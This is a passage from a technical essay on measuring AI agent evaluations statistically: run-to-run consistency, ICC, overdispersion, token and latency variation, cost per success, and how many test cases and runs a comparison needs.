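The paper treats a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent and concludes that GPT-5 is both more capable and more reliable than GPT-4o. The reliability claim holds at level 1, where GPT-5's results varied less from run to run, but at level 2 the two models varied by almost the same amount. At level 3, GPT-5 had twice GPT-4o's ICC but also twice its within-case variance. GPT-4o varied less there because it failed nearly every time, and its ICC was low because its results also differed little between questions.

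At level 3, GPT-5 was steadier than GPT-4o relative to its accuracy. Its within-case variance was 38% of the largest possible at 44.2% accuracy, against about 70% for GPT-4o at 6.6%. These shares equal 1 minus the ICC. In absolute terms, though, GPT-5's score will move more than GPT-4o's when someone reruns the level 3 questions.

The ICC can't measure consistency by itself because it also depends on how much the cases differ. A hypothetical agent with a 50% chance of success on every case has an ICC of 0, which seems right. But an agent with a 99% chance on every case also has an ICC of 0, even though it nearly always succeeds, because the cases don't differ.

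The choice of cases can also raise the ICC with no change in the agent. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 cases, and we add 150 trivial cases that it always passes and 150 impossible ones that it always fails. The accuracy stays at 50%, and the average within-case variance falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 only because the new cases have none. The ICC rises from 0 to 0.75, the threshold for "good" reliability in the guideline that Mustahsan and colleagues use.

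They acknowledge that a low ICC may mean that the tasks are too similar in difficulty, and recommend reporting the within-case variance as well. But their rule that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises is too strict. An agent that always passes half of its cases and always fails the other half has an ICC of 1. If a new version passes every case 99% of the time, the ICC drops to 0, so under this rule the gain in accuracy from 50% to 99% would not be trustworthy.

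FRAMES gives a clearer example of a more accurate agent being less consistent from run to run. GPT-5 with search scored 77.3%, against 63.5% for GPT-4o with search, but its within-case variance was higher, at 0.089 against 0.063. Its ICC was also lower, at 0.496 against 0.735, which likewise indicates less consistency.

The paper also reports that the ICC falls as runs accumulate and settles after 8 to 32 runs. Much of this fall seems to come from the formula, which uses the variance of the observed case averages as σ_b². With T runs per case, that variance also includes σ_w² / T of within-case noise. For GPT-5 at level 1, this predicts an ICC of 0.797 after two runs, which matches the reported value, compared with 0.774 after 64. Subtracting σ_w² / T from the variance removes the drift, although an ICC from two runs is still imprecise.

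The ICC is a good measure of how far a single run can be trusted to show which cases an agent can and can't do. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses it to compare agent configurations instead of test cases, so a high value there means that a single run is a good guide to which configuration is better.

### When repeated runs agree too often

All these calculations assume that each run of a case succeeds independently and with the same probability. The number of successes in m runs then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m coin tosses. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found overdispersion, meaning more variation than a binomial distribution has, on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and on Toolathlon, a test of agents that use tools.

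Their starting point was a Rasch model, which predicts p from the agent's ability and the case's difficulty. They then let the true p vary around this prediction according to a beta distribution. A parameter κ controls how closely it stays to the prediction, and the variance of the number of successes becomes

m × p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1) / (κ + 1))

With ten runs and a predicted p of 0.5, the binomial standard deviation is 1.6 successes. If κ is 4, the standard deviation rises to 2.6, so extreme results such as 0 or 10 successes become much more common.

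This beta-binomial model fitted both tests much better. The agents' ranking stayed almost the same, with a correlation of at least 0.995, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can find known security flaws in software, a beta-binomial model also predicted held-out results better than a binomial one, by about seven standard errors.

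Overdispersion can occur without making a rerun of the same test noisier than the first formula implies. An agent may be unusually good at one case for its overall ability, as Claude Opus 5.5 was at dividing the money from the truck sale. Its runs of that case will then tend to all pass, and so agree more often than a Rasch model predicts. Such differences make results on new cases harder to predict, but they make a rerun of the old cases steadier because the true success rates are closer to 0 and 1.

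A server fault that ruins many runs on the same afternoon has the opposite effect, because it makes the runs of a case fail together. It can also shift the whole score when the tester repeats the test on another day. The tester can't separate these explanations using counts of successes alone, but could do so by spreading the runs over several days and comparing results within and between days.

### Has consistency improved?

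Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on the GAIA questions and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after removing 24 tasks with known errors. The temperature was 0 wherever the model allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is the average over cases of

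(2p − 1)²

which is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. It equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so it is the within-case variance turned upside down. Unlike the ICC, it gives a score of 0.96 to the agent that passes every case 99% of the time.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest did not reliably do better on both tests. The Princeton group's summary, *Key Findings*, adds that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways.

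Part of the pattern may come from the measure, which rates an agent that always fails as perfectly consistent. On the ThinkingBox tasks, MiniMax-M2.5 passed 0.19% of attempts, so its outcome consistency would be above 0.99, while Claude Opus 5 would score about 0.84. Trivial and impossible cases raise this measure, as they do the ICC.

Using five runs can also make the score inaccurate in the other direction. A case with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly between successes and failures, and the score averages 0.2.

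The conclusion that consistency has hardly improved may also be out of date. The study's newest models include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but not Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, the two that stand out on ThinkingBox. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 attempts, compared with 70 for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-6 Astra passed 231, compared with 128 for GPT-5.4. A recent model can still be erratic, though, as Kimi-K3 passed only 68. These results come from one test, and some of the gain reflects higher accuracy, but that doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's improvement, since its average was lower than GPT-5.4's.

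### The noise in completion percentages

The formula for the spread also works for partial credit. If vᵢ is the variance of the completion percentage of case i between runs, the standard deviation of the case average is

√(v₁ + … + v_N) / N

For the invented agent, this is 10 points, half the 20 points for full success. With partial credit, an agent that fails B after completing three of its five steps scores 60% on that case instead of 0.

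Completion percentage can also add noise. The agent never finishes D, so D adds no spread to the full success rate. But its completion percentage was 25%, 10% and 40% across the three runs, which moves the case average. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, has a real example. On one group of 18 tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash never got every decision right in any of three attempts, so its full success never varied. Its partial-credit score still had a mean spread of 0.202 across attempts, higher than the 0.166 on a group of tasks that it sometimes completed.

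A score that varies less from run to run isn't necessarily better at detecting improvement, because it may also rise less when the agent improves. The table compares two improvements in the per-step success rate for a 20-step case in which a run ends at the first failed step. The last column is the gain in the score divided by the standard deviation of single-run scores before the improvement.

| Success rate of a step | Score | Before | After | Standard deviation, points | Gain / standard deviation |
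|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% to 96% | Full success | 35.8% | 44.2% | 48 | 0.17 |
| 95% to 96% | Completion | 60.9% | 67.0% | 37 | 0.16 |
| 80% to 82% | Full success | 1.2% | 1.9% | 11 | 0.07 |
| 80% to 82% | Completion | 19.8% | 22.3% | 21 | 0.12 |

For the stronger agent, completion varies less from run to run than full success but doesn't show the improvement any more clearly. For the weaker agent, completion varies twice as much as full success but shows the improvement more clearly, because full success barely changes. Partial credit therefore helps most on cases the agent seldom finishes.

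Partial credit would reduce run-to-run variation more if steps failed independently and the agent carried on after each failure. With 20 independent steps and a 50% chance of passing each, the completion percentage would have a standard deviation of 11 points. If all 20 steps passed or failed together, the standard deviation would be 50 points, the same as for a single pass-or-fail result.

There is much less published evidence on actual completion percentages than on full success. Mustahsan and colleagues note that their analysis assumes right-or-wrong answers and would need reworking for partial credit. An inconsistent model judge may also add more noise to partial-credit scores than to right-or-wrong scores, because partial credit requires more decisions that can vary between runs.

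For continuous scores, *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* first measures how consistently an agent's runs meet a basic requirement for a genuine attempt, and then how much scores vary among the runs that meet it. This separates an agent that sometimes produces nothing usable from one whose finished work varies in quality. Excluding the runs that fail the requirement selects runs by their outcome, which can bias the variance estimate, so the paper reports the variance both with and without them.

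## Variation in token counts and latency

Two runs with the same score can differ widely in cost and speed. An airline's agent may book a ticket in four calls to the model one day and in nine the next, perhaps because on the second day it first read the wrong page of the fare rules. The completion percentage is 100% both times, but the airline pays more for the second run and the customer waits longer.

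### Four kinds of token

Input tokens are everything the model reads in a call, including the opening prompt, its own earlier responses and tool results. Output tokens are everything it generates. Reasoning tokens are the output tokens it generates to work through the problem before it answers or calls a tool. Cached tokens are input tokens for which the server saved its calculations from an earlier call, so it can skip most of the work of processing them again. Adding up all four would therefore count some tokens twice.

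Companies report token counts differently. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of 43 developers' everyday work with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Claude Code's input-token field excludes text that the server reads from or writes to its cache, while Codex's input total includes cached text. The median call read about 119,000 cached tokens and 875 new ones, so comparing the two fields directly could make Claude's input look more than a hundred times smaller than it is. Codex also reports reasoning tokens separately (41% of its output), while Claude Code reports only total output.

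Cost depends on the type of token. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for GPT-5 at the time of its tests as $1.25 per million new input tokens, $0.125 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic also charges for writing text to the cache.

### Why input grows faster than the number of calls

A model remembers nothing between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole history each time. If the opening prompt has L tokens and each round adds g more, call k reads L + (k − 1)g tokens. Over K calls, the total input is

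K × L + g × K(K − 1) / 2

and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Here are the totals for an opening prompt of 3,000 tokens and rounds that add 1,000 tokens each, 200 from the model and 800 from a tool.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 75,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 250,000 | 4,000 |
| 40 | 900,000 | 8,000 |

Going from 20 to 40 calls doubles the output but multiplies the input by 3.6. These sizes are modest compared with Zhu and colleagues' logs, where calls that enlarged the context added an average of 1,700 to 1,800 tokens. Input makes up 98% of all tokens in the 20-call run, and Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured 99% in *TokenCast* for GPT-5.4 on software repairs from SWE-bench Verified.

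The total grows more slowly if the scaffold replaces a nearly full context with a summary. This happened at least once in 4.5% of the Claude Code sessions and 18.4% of the Codex sessions.

Caching lowers the cost of a run but not its token count. Only 22,000 of the 250,000 input tokens in the 20-call run are new. At the GPT-5 prices above, the run would cost 35 cents without a cache and just under 10 cents with a perfect one. With the perfect cache, output would be less than 2% of the tokens but 42% of the cost.

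In practice, output's share of tokens and cost varies a lot. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) tested the model Kimi K3 on software repairs. Output made up 2.7% of tokens and 51% of cost, so Smékal concluded that trimming the input would save little compared with reducing the number of rounds. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, output made up only 0.3% of tokens and 11% of cost, while cached text made up 60% of cost. Developers with such long sessions could save a good deal by shortening the context.

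### What a detour costs

Every token that enters the context is read again in each later call. Ouyang and colleagues express this as an exact rule. If one part of a run adds g tokens to the context and n calls follow, those calls read n × g additional tokens in total.

Suppose the agent in the 20-call run makes one unnecessary call after its fifth, opening a long file that adds 10,000 tokens to the context. The extra call reads the 8,000 tokens already there, and the 15 remaining calls each read 10,000 more, which adds 158,000 input tokens, or 63%, to the run. The same extra call just before the last call would add 32,000 tokens, or 13%. With perfect caching at the GPT-5 prices, the early extra call raises the cost by about 34%, because most of the added tokens are billed at the cheaper cached rate.

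If the detour also leads the agent to make more calls, the two effects multiply. With the same prompt and growth as before, the agent reads about twice as many tokens in a 24-call run as in a 16-call run. Modest differences in the number of calls can therefore produce large differences in token counts.

### How far apart runs of the same task are

Bai and colleagues ran eight models four times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified cases, in the OpenHands scaffold. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a case used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but in extreme cases it used up to 30 times as many. The absolute difference between runs was also larger on cases that used more tokens. The newest of the eight models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, are now old.

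The ratio of the highest token count to the lowest tends to rise with the number of runs, because a new run can widen the range but not narrow it. The geometric standard deviation (GSD) does not have this problem. It equals e^s, where s is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the token counts. Three runs of 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 tokens have a GSD of 2, because each count is twice the one before. A GSD of 1 means all runs used the same number of tokens.

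Smékal ran Kimi K3 15 times in each of many set-ups, which differed in the task description and in how long the model reasoned. The median geometric standard deviation (GSD) of the cost was 1.34. If costs are log-normally distributed, a GSD of 1.34 means that about two thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the median cost, and two runs of the same task would typically differ by a factor of about 1.4.

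The same figure can be used to estimate the ratio of the highest run to the lowest in other studies. The highest and lowest of four draws from a bell curve are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart, and for ten draws the average gap is 3.08. The typical ratio is therefore 1.34^2.06, or 1.8, for four runs and 1.34^3.08, or 2.5, for ten.

Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) provide a check on the ten-run figure in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ten times on each of 33 programming tasks, in both a tidy and a messy version of the same software.

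| Study | Runs compared | Typical ratio of highest to lowest | Ratio implied by a GSD of 1.34 | Largest ratio reported |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 | About 2 | 1.8 | 30 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt | 10 | About 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The agreement is surprisingly good given that the studies used different models, scaffolds and tasks, and that Smékal measured dollars instead of tokens. A log-normal distribution with a GSD of 1.34 also implies that 81% of ten-run groups have a ratio above 2, and Trivedi and Schmitt found that 72% did.

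The bell curve fails at the extremes, however. With that spread, a 30-fold difference among four runs should practically never happen. Either some tasks have a much larger GSD than others, or runs occasionally go wrong in ways the curve doesn't describe, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop. The GSD describes ordinary variation, so testers should separately report the runs that use the most tokens.

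In Smékal's results, the spread in dollars across runs rose almost in proportion to the average cost, so a task that cost ten times as much had about 12 times the spread. Relative to average cost, runs of expensive tasks varied only slightly more than runs of cheap ones. This suggests a simpler explanation for the wider spread on costly tasks than the one given by Bai and colleagues, who take it as a sign that agents become less stable on complex work.

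Changes to the set-up can matter more than run-to-run variation. Kimi K3 cost an average of 12 cents per run at its lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at its highest. Reducing a full task description to a short user story raised the cost by about 30% on average (plausible range 5% to 59%), with increases on individual tasks from 13% to 115%. None of the descriptions made runs noticeably more or less consistent. The scaffold can also have a large effect. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, the median SWE-bench run of Qwen3.8-27B used 526,000 tokens in one scaffold and 211,500 in another.

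### Spending, success and difficulty

More expensive runs aren't much more likely to succeed. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs of a case by cost and found that the success rate rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents reopened and re-edited the same files much more often.

A larger token budget could still help despite this result, because the experimenters did not assign token use at random. An agent stops once it finds the fault but keeps using tokens while it is stuck, so failure can cause high token use as well as result from it. Measuring the effect of a larger budget requires runs with different token limits.

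Human ratings of difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens a task will need. The SWE-bench cases come with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need, which Bai and colleagues grouped into under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and over an hour. The rank correlation between these ratings and the tokens used (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.32. This measure compares cases in pairs and is positive if the case rated harder usually uses more tokens, and 0 if there is no relation.

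The tau-b of 0.32 understates the relation a little, because with only three levels of difficulty many pairs of cases have the same rating, and tau-b cannot exceed about 0.82 even if the ratings are otherwise perfect. When two cases had different ratings, the one rated harder used more tokens at least 70% of the time. That is better than chance but of little help in setting a budget for a single case. Of the cases rated under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average case rated over an hour.

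### Can anyone predict the bill?

The models can't predict their own token use well. Before each model started the task, Bai and colleagues let it inspect the software and estimate how many tokens it would use. The correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model tended to guess too low.

Ouyang and colleagues instead trained a forecasting program on recorded runs. The median GPT-5.4 run on SWE-bench used 245,000 to 315,000 tokens, depending on the scaffold. Before a run began, the program's average error was 144,000 tokens, compared with 179,000 for always guessing the median of past runs, so knowing the task description helped only a little. Once the agent was working, the program could use the calls so far to forecast the rest, and its average error fell to 80,000 tokens, compared with 130,000 for the simple guess.

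One trial run predicts a task's cost better than the task's description does. Smékal predicted the cost of a new task under 32 set-ups, using results from four other tasks. The typical error was 161% without a trial run and 36% after one, which cost 11 cents. Ten trial runs reduced the error only to 25%. A tester therefore learns most of what they can about a task's cost from a single run, but later runs will still vary in cost.

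### Three measures of time

Latency can refer to three different lengths of time:

- Call latency is the time from sending one request to the model until its last token arrives.
- Summed call time is the total of these latencies over a run.
- Elapsed time is the time from the start of the run to its end, which is what a customer experiences.

Suppose an agent makes four model calls of 5 seconds each and waits 2 minutes for a software test. Its summed call time is 20 seconds and its elapsed time is 140 seconds. Another agent gives parts of its work to three helper agents at once, and each spends 60 seconds calling the model. The helpers' summed call time is 180 seconds, but only 60 seconds pass. A faster model would shorten the second agent's elapsed time much more than the first's.

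Helper agents can also blur the split between model time and tool time, because a log may record a helper as a tool even though it spends much of its time on its own model calls. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) gives average times of 322 to 916 seconds for such helper calls on GAIA questions, depending on the model set-up. Counting all of that as tool time would make the model look much faster than it was.

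### Where the time goes

A request first waits in a queue until the server has room for it. The server then processes the prompt, which takes longer when it contains more new text, and generates the response one token at a time. Tool calls and retries add to the run's total time.

| Part | What makes it longer | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing | Other users' requests | Time to the first token |
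| Reading the prompt | New text, and old text no longer in the cache | Time to the first token |
| Generating tokens | Longer responses, more reasoning, a busy server | Time from the first token to the last |
| Tools | Slow commands, websites and software tests | Time between a tool call and its result |
| Retries | Server errors and time-outs | Only in logs that record every attempt |

A tester who uses a model over the internet usually can't separate queueing time from the time spent processing the prompt, because both come before the first token arrives. Zhu and colleagues estimate that Codex took 3.1 seconds per call to produce its first token and then generated about 61 tokens a second, so a median-length response in their data, 214 tokens, would take about 6.6 seconds. Ouyang and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 are similar. Its median SWE-bench run lasted 129 seconds and took 20 or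 21 calls, which is about 6 seconds for each call and any tool use that followed.

Speed varied widely around these middle values. For both coding agents, the standard deviation of tokens per second was more than half the mean. Some of this variation comes from the mix of models in the logs, and some from changing server conditions.

The cache also affects speed. It supplied 95.7% of input tokens in the developers' sessions, but servers discard saved calculations after a while. Most of these losses occurred because a developer paused too long before typing the next request. As a result, the servers reprocessed 3.8 tokens for every new one. A test without a human avoids these pauses, but a very slow tool could have the same effect. Two runs with identical token counts can therefore have different costs and latencies.

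Only 4% of tool calls in the logs took longer than a minute, but they made up 85% of all tool time. An agent's choice to run the full set of software tests three times instead of once may affect elapsed time more than anything the model does.

Retries are easy to miss, and if a scaffold logs only the attempt that worked, the tester's records will understate the cost and the wait. Ouyang and colleagues allowed up to four retries per call and counted each request and its retries as one call, with their tokens added together.

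### The effect of load

Queueing theory shows why a busy server slows down so sharply. Take a server that handles one request at a time, with requests arriving at random and needing 2 seconds each on average. In the standard model of such a queue, in which processing times also vary at random (they follow an exponential distribution), the average time from arrival to completion is

processing time / (1 − load)

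where load is the share of time that the server is busy. The 99th percentile, the time that only one request in a hundred exceeds, is 4.6 times the average.

| Load | Average time | 99th percentile |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4 s | 18 s |
| 80% | 10 s | 46 s |
| 90% | 20 s | 92 s |

Real model servers process many requests together, so their numbers will differ. But their waiting times also rise steeply near full capacity, and the increase is largest for the slowest requests.

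Slow calls are a particular problem for agents because they make so many calls. If 1% of calls are very slow and the calls are independent, 18% of 20-call runs will include at least one slow call. In practice, a busy period may last for minutes and slow down many calls in the same run. The delays then don't average out within the run, so elapsed times vary more than they would if calls were independent.

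### Repeated runs of a small task

Papers report the elapsed time of repeated runs of one agent task much less often than they report token counts. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Good to Go*, timed an agent that checks the clock, looks up the weather in Beijing and adds it to a log file. The runs took 7.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2.9 seconds and a 99th percentile of 16.7 seconds. When a program repeated the same tool calls without the model, the average fell to 0.9 seconds and the standard deviation to 0.2 seconds. The model calls therefore caused nearly all of the delay and most of the variation on this task.

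The paper comes partly from a company and promotes its own replay system, and it doesn't state how many runs are behind the model's times. With 100 runs, a 99th percentile would depend on the slowest one or two. Still, the numbers are consistent with each other. A log-normal distribution with the reported mean and standard deviation has a geometric standard deviation of 1.43 and a 99th percentile of 16.9 seconds, almost exactly the measured value. A normal distribution would put the 99th percentile at only 14.6 seconds, because it has no long tail of slow runs.

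### How time-outs turn slow runs into failures

Most tests stop a run that reaches a fixed time limit and count it as failed. The same log-normal distribution shows how much the choice of limit matters. The last column shows the results if a busier server makes every run 30% slower.

| Time limit | Runs cut off, normal load | Runs cut off, 30% slower |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 s | 19% | 45% |
| 15 s | 2% | 10% |
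| 20 s | 0.3% | 2% |

If the agent, given unlimited time, would succeed in 90% of both fast and slow runs, a 15-second limit lowers its score to 88% on a normal day and 81% on a busy one. The score is 7 points lower on the busy day even though the agent is the same. The loss would be smaller if slow runs tend to fail anyway. A time limit is part of the set-up, like the memory limits in Anthropic's tests.

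Limits on the number of calls have the same effect. Smékal at first stopped every run after 60 rounds, which cut off 112 runs. With the limit raised to 120 rounds, 108 of those runs finished successfully. The original limit had mostly affected runs with short task descriptions, because these need more rounds. Keeping it would have made short descriptions appear to lower the success rate, although the final results showed no clear effect.

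A limit also distorts the record of cost and time. When a run is cut off at 60 rounds, the tester knows only that it needed more than 60. Leaving such runs out makes the agent look faster and cheaper than it is. Recording them at the limit is better, but the average is still too low. The median avoids this bias as long as fewer than half of the runs reach the limit, because it doesn't depend on how long the slowest runs would have lasted.

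Limits save money, and forecasts can make them more efficient. Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets. Stopping runs based on a forecast used 21% fewer tokens on average than a fixed budget, while letting the same share of runs reach their recorded end. In the replay, they did not check whether those runs had solved the task, so the results don't show how the rule would affect the success rate.

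### Choosing a summary

The mean is the right figure for a budget, because multiplying it by the number of runs gives the total bill. It can be far above the median, which describes a typical run, when a few runs are very expensive. The developers' sessions in Zhu and colleagues' logs had a mean cost of $9.70 and a median of $0.61, and the most expensive 1% cost more than about $178 each. Multiplying the median by the 4,265 sessions would give a budget of about $2,600 for a total bill of roughly $40,000. These sessions contained very different work, so the gap is much larger than it would be for repeated runs of one task. With a GSD of 1.34, the mean is only about 4% above the median.

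For latency, a percentile is often more useful than either. An airline that promises an answer within a minute needs to know how many customers wait longer than that. Estimating a high percentile takes many runs, however, and adding up the percentiles of separate calls doesn't give the percentile of the whole run, because the calls are rarely all slow in the same run.

Removing outliers before averaging can understate token use. Trivedi and Schmitt dropped every run that was more than 50% above or below the median of its group, which removed 9.7% of runs. Token counts are skewed toward high values, so this rule removes more high runs than low ones. In a log-normal distribution with a GSD of 1.34, 8.3% of runs are more than 50% above the median and 0.9% are more than 50% below it. The total of 9.2% is close to the actual share, so about nine in ten of the discarded runs were probably high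 ones. In such a distribution, the rule would lower the average by roughly 5%.

That error is serious in a budget but matters less in a comparison, because the filter lowers both averages. Trivedi and Schmitt's main finding, that the agent used 7.1% fewer input tokens on tidy code, would change only if tidy and messy code produced different shares of runs with very high token use. They warn that a 10% difference on a single task may be noise. Tidy code reduced token use on 16 of the 27 main tasks and increased it on 11.

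### Cost per success

An average over successful runs alone leaves out the money spent on failures. The cost per success includes it:

cost of all runs / number of successful runs

which is the same as the mean cost of a run divided by the success rate. Suppose the invented agent uses 50,000 tokens for every step it attempts and stops at its first failure. It attempted 65 steps over its three runs of the test, or 3.25 million tokens, and completed a case seven times. The successful attempts averaged 271,000 tokens, but the cost per success was 464,000.

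The gap grows when failures use more resources. Trivedi and Schmitt cite an earlier study, *SWE-Effi*, in which failed attempts used four times as many resources as successful ones. In Bai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the 100 cases that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models can't detect when they are unable to solve a case, so they continue working on it.

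Counting only the cost of successful runs can reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose one agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs, with each success costing $1 and each failure $2. A second agent succeeds in 50 of 100, with each success costing $0.80 and each failure $3.20. The second agent is 20% cheaper on successful runs, but when failed runs are included, it costs $4.00 per success, compared with $1.50 for the first.

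The less capable agent may also seem to use few tokens because it solves only the easy cases, which require fewer. Comparing token use on cases that all agents solve avoids this bias. When Bai and colleagues did this, the models ranked in nearly the same order by token use as on the cases that all of them failed, so the differences came from the models' behavior rather than from which cases they solved.

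Cost per success also has a weakness, because a company might read it as the price of getting one more success by running the agent again. That is roughly right for cases B and C, which the invented agent sometimes completes, but not for D, which it never completed. More attempts at D might only add cost.

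## How many test cases and runs a comparison needs

Suppose agent X scores 52% on a test and agent Y scores 48%. Repeated runs can show whether X is better on these test cases or was just lucky. How well we can tell whether its lead would hold on other cases of the same kind depends mainly on how many cases the test has.

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, give an extreme example of a score that drops sharply when the test conditions vary. They recorded a model's successful clicks and keystrokes on OSWorld, a test of desktop tasks, and wrote a script that replays them without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1% and the model 70.6%. On their own test, which varies the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script scored 6.9% and the model 45.7%. Rerunning OSWorld would not have exposed the script, because every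 rerun starts from the same state.

Most testers want results that apply beyond the cases in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the cases as a random sample from a much larger imaginary collection, so that the margin of error accounts for chance in which cases were picked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives exceptions where only the cases in the test matter, such as a driving test whose questions are all published.

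### Runs needed on a fixed set of cases

Let σ be the standard deviation of an agent's whole-test score across runs, and Δ the true difference between two agents' scores. If each agent runs the test n times, the difference between their average scores has a standard error (the standard deviation of an estimate) of σ√(2/n).

By convention, a tester accepts a difference as real if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when the agents are equally good. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So Δ has to be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives

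n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

or about 15.7 times the squared ratio of spread to difference. With a spread of 1.5 points, the median in the 60,000 runs of Bjarnason and colleagues, each agent needs 9 runs to detect a difference of 2 points and 36 to detect 1 point. These are also the figures they publish. For a 95% chance of detecting 2 points, the number rises from 9 to 15.

Small differences are expensive to detect. Running a 500-case test 36 times takes 18,000 attempts per agent. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $3.26 per task for agents on a public leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified. At that price, 18,000 attempts would cost about $59,000 per agent.

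The variation in each case's results gives a much better estimate of the formula's σ than the standard deviation of a few whole-test scores. In Wang's example, with 100 cases, five runs and a 50% chance of passing each case, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71% using the five total scores, but only 3% using the results for each case.

The formula also works for token counts and costs if σ and Δ are measured on a logarithmic scale. Smékal found a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34 in the cost of repeated runs, so σ is ln 1.34, or 0.293. A 10% difference in cost is ln 1.1, or 0.095, so detecting it on one task takes about 148 runs per agent, while detecting a doubling takes only 3. These counts assume the tester already knows σ. If the tester has to estimate σ from the same six runs (three per agent), the chance of detecting a doubling is closer to 60%, and five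 runs per agent would be safer.

The 148 runs can be divided among several tasks. Running 50 tasks three times each is enough to detect an average difference of 10% across those tasks, if they all have the same spread.

### New cases or more repeats

For a conclusion about other cases of the same kind, the variance of an agent's average score is

σ_b² / n + σ_w² / (nT)

where n is now the number of cases, T the number of runs of each, σ_b² the between-case variance and σ_w² the within-case variance. More repeats reduce only the second part, while more cases reduce both.

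If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, the second part is fixed too, so the best plan is to use as many different cases as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs when the between-case variance is five times the within-case variance. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 cases run four times each than with 10 cases run 40 times each. By the same formula, running 400 cases once each would give a standard error almost half lower than running 100 cases four times each.

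Repeating each test case, no matter how many times, can narrow the margin of error by at most 1 − √ICC, where ICC is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between cases. At an ICC of 0.6, the limit is 23%. Zhou, Wen and colleagues measured this limit for 16 models on 99 programming problems in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), and found a median of 14% and a maximum of 23%. These models wrote each program in a single response at a low temperature. The limit could be higher for agents because their results may vary more between runs.

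Lowering the temperature is no substitute for more runs. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies across questions, spread evenly between 0 and 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it either always passes or always fails a given question. This removes the within-case variance but triples the between-case variance, which repeated runs can't reduce.

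Repeats make more sense when new cases are expensive. If a new case costs c_case and a run costs c_run, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per case is

√((σ_w² / σ_b²) × (c_case / c_run))

If a case costs $500 to write and check, a run costs $2, and the ICC is 0.6, the best number of runs per case is 13. But if 50 agents will take the same test, each agent's share of the cost of a case is $10, and the best number falls to 2. A tester can estimate the two variances from a pilot with two or three runs per case.

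### Runs of the same case are not independent

Counting every run as independent evidence is a common mistake. Suppose an agent attempts 100 cases 10 times each, passes half of the 1,000 runs, and has an ICC of 0.6. The total variance of a single result is 0.25, of which 0.15 is between cases and 0.10 is between runs of the same case.

| Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---:|
| All 1,000 runs treated as independent: √(0.25 / 1,000) | 1.6 points |
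| Rerunning the same 100 cases: √(0.10 / 1,000) | 1.0 points |
| Drawing 100 new cases: √(0.15 / 100 + 0.10 / 1,000) | 4.0 points |

The standard error of 1.6 points is too large for the same cases and much too small for new ones. For new cases, the true variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, which is 6.4 here, so the true standard error is 2.5 times as large.

In real data, Zhou and colleagues found that treating all runs as independent gave margins of error about half as wide as they should be for new problems and about twice as wide for the same problems. In their simulations, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. With correct intervals, the data did not show which was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

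The mistake is still common in work on agents. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a confidence interval that divides by the total number of runs, although the same paper gives the correct variance formula. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) pools 250 results from five runs of a 50-task test into one interval, so it counts each task five times. If the ICC were 0.6, that interval would be too narrow by a factor of 1.8 for estimating performance on new tasks.

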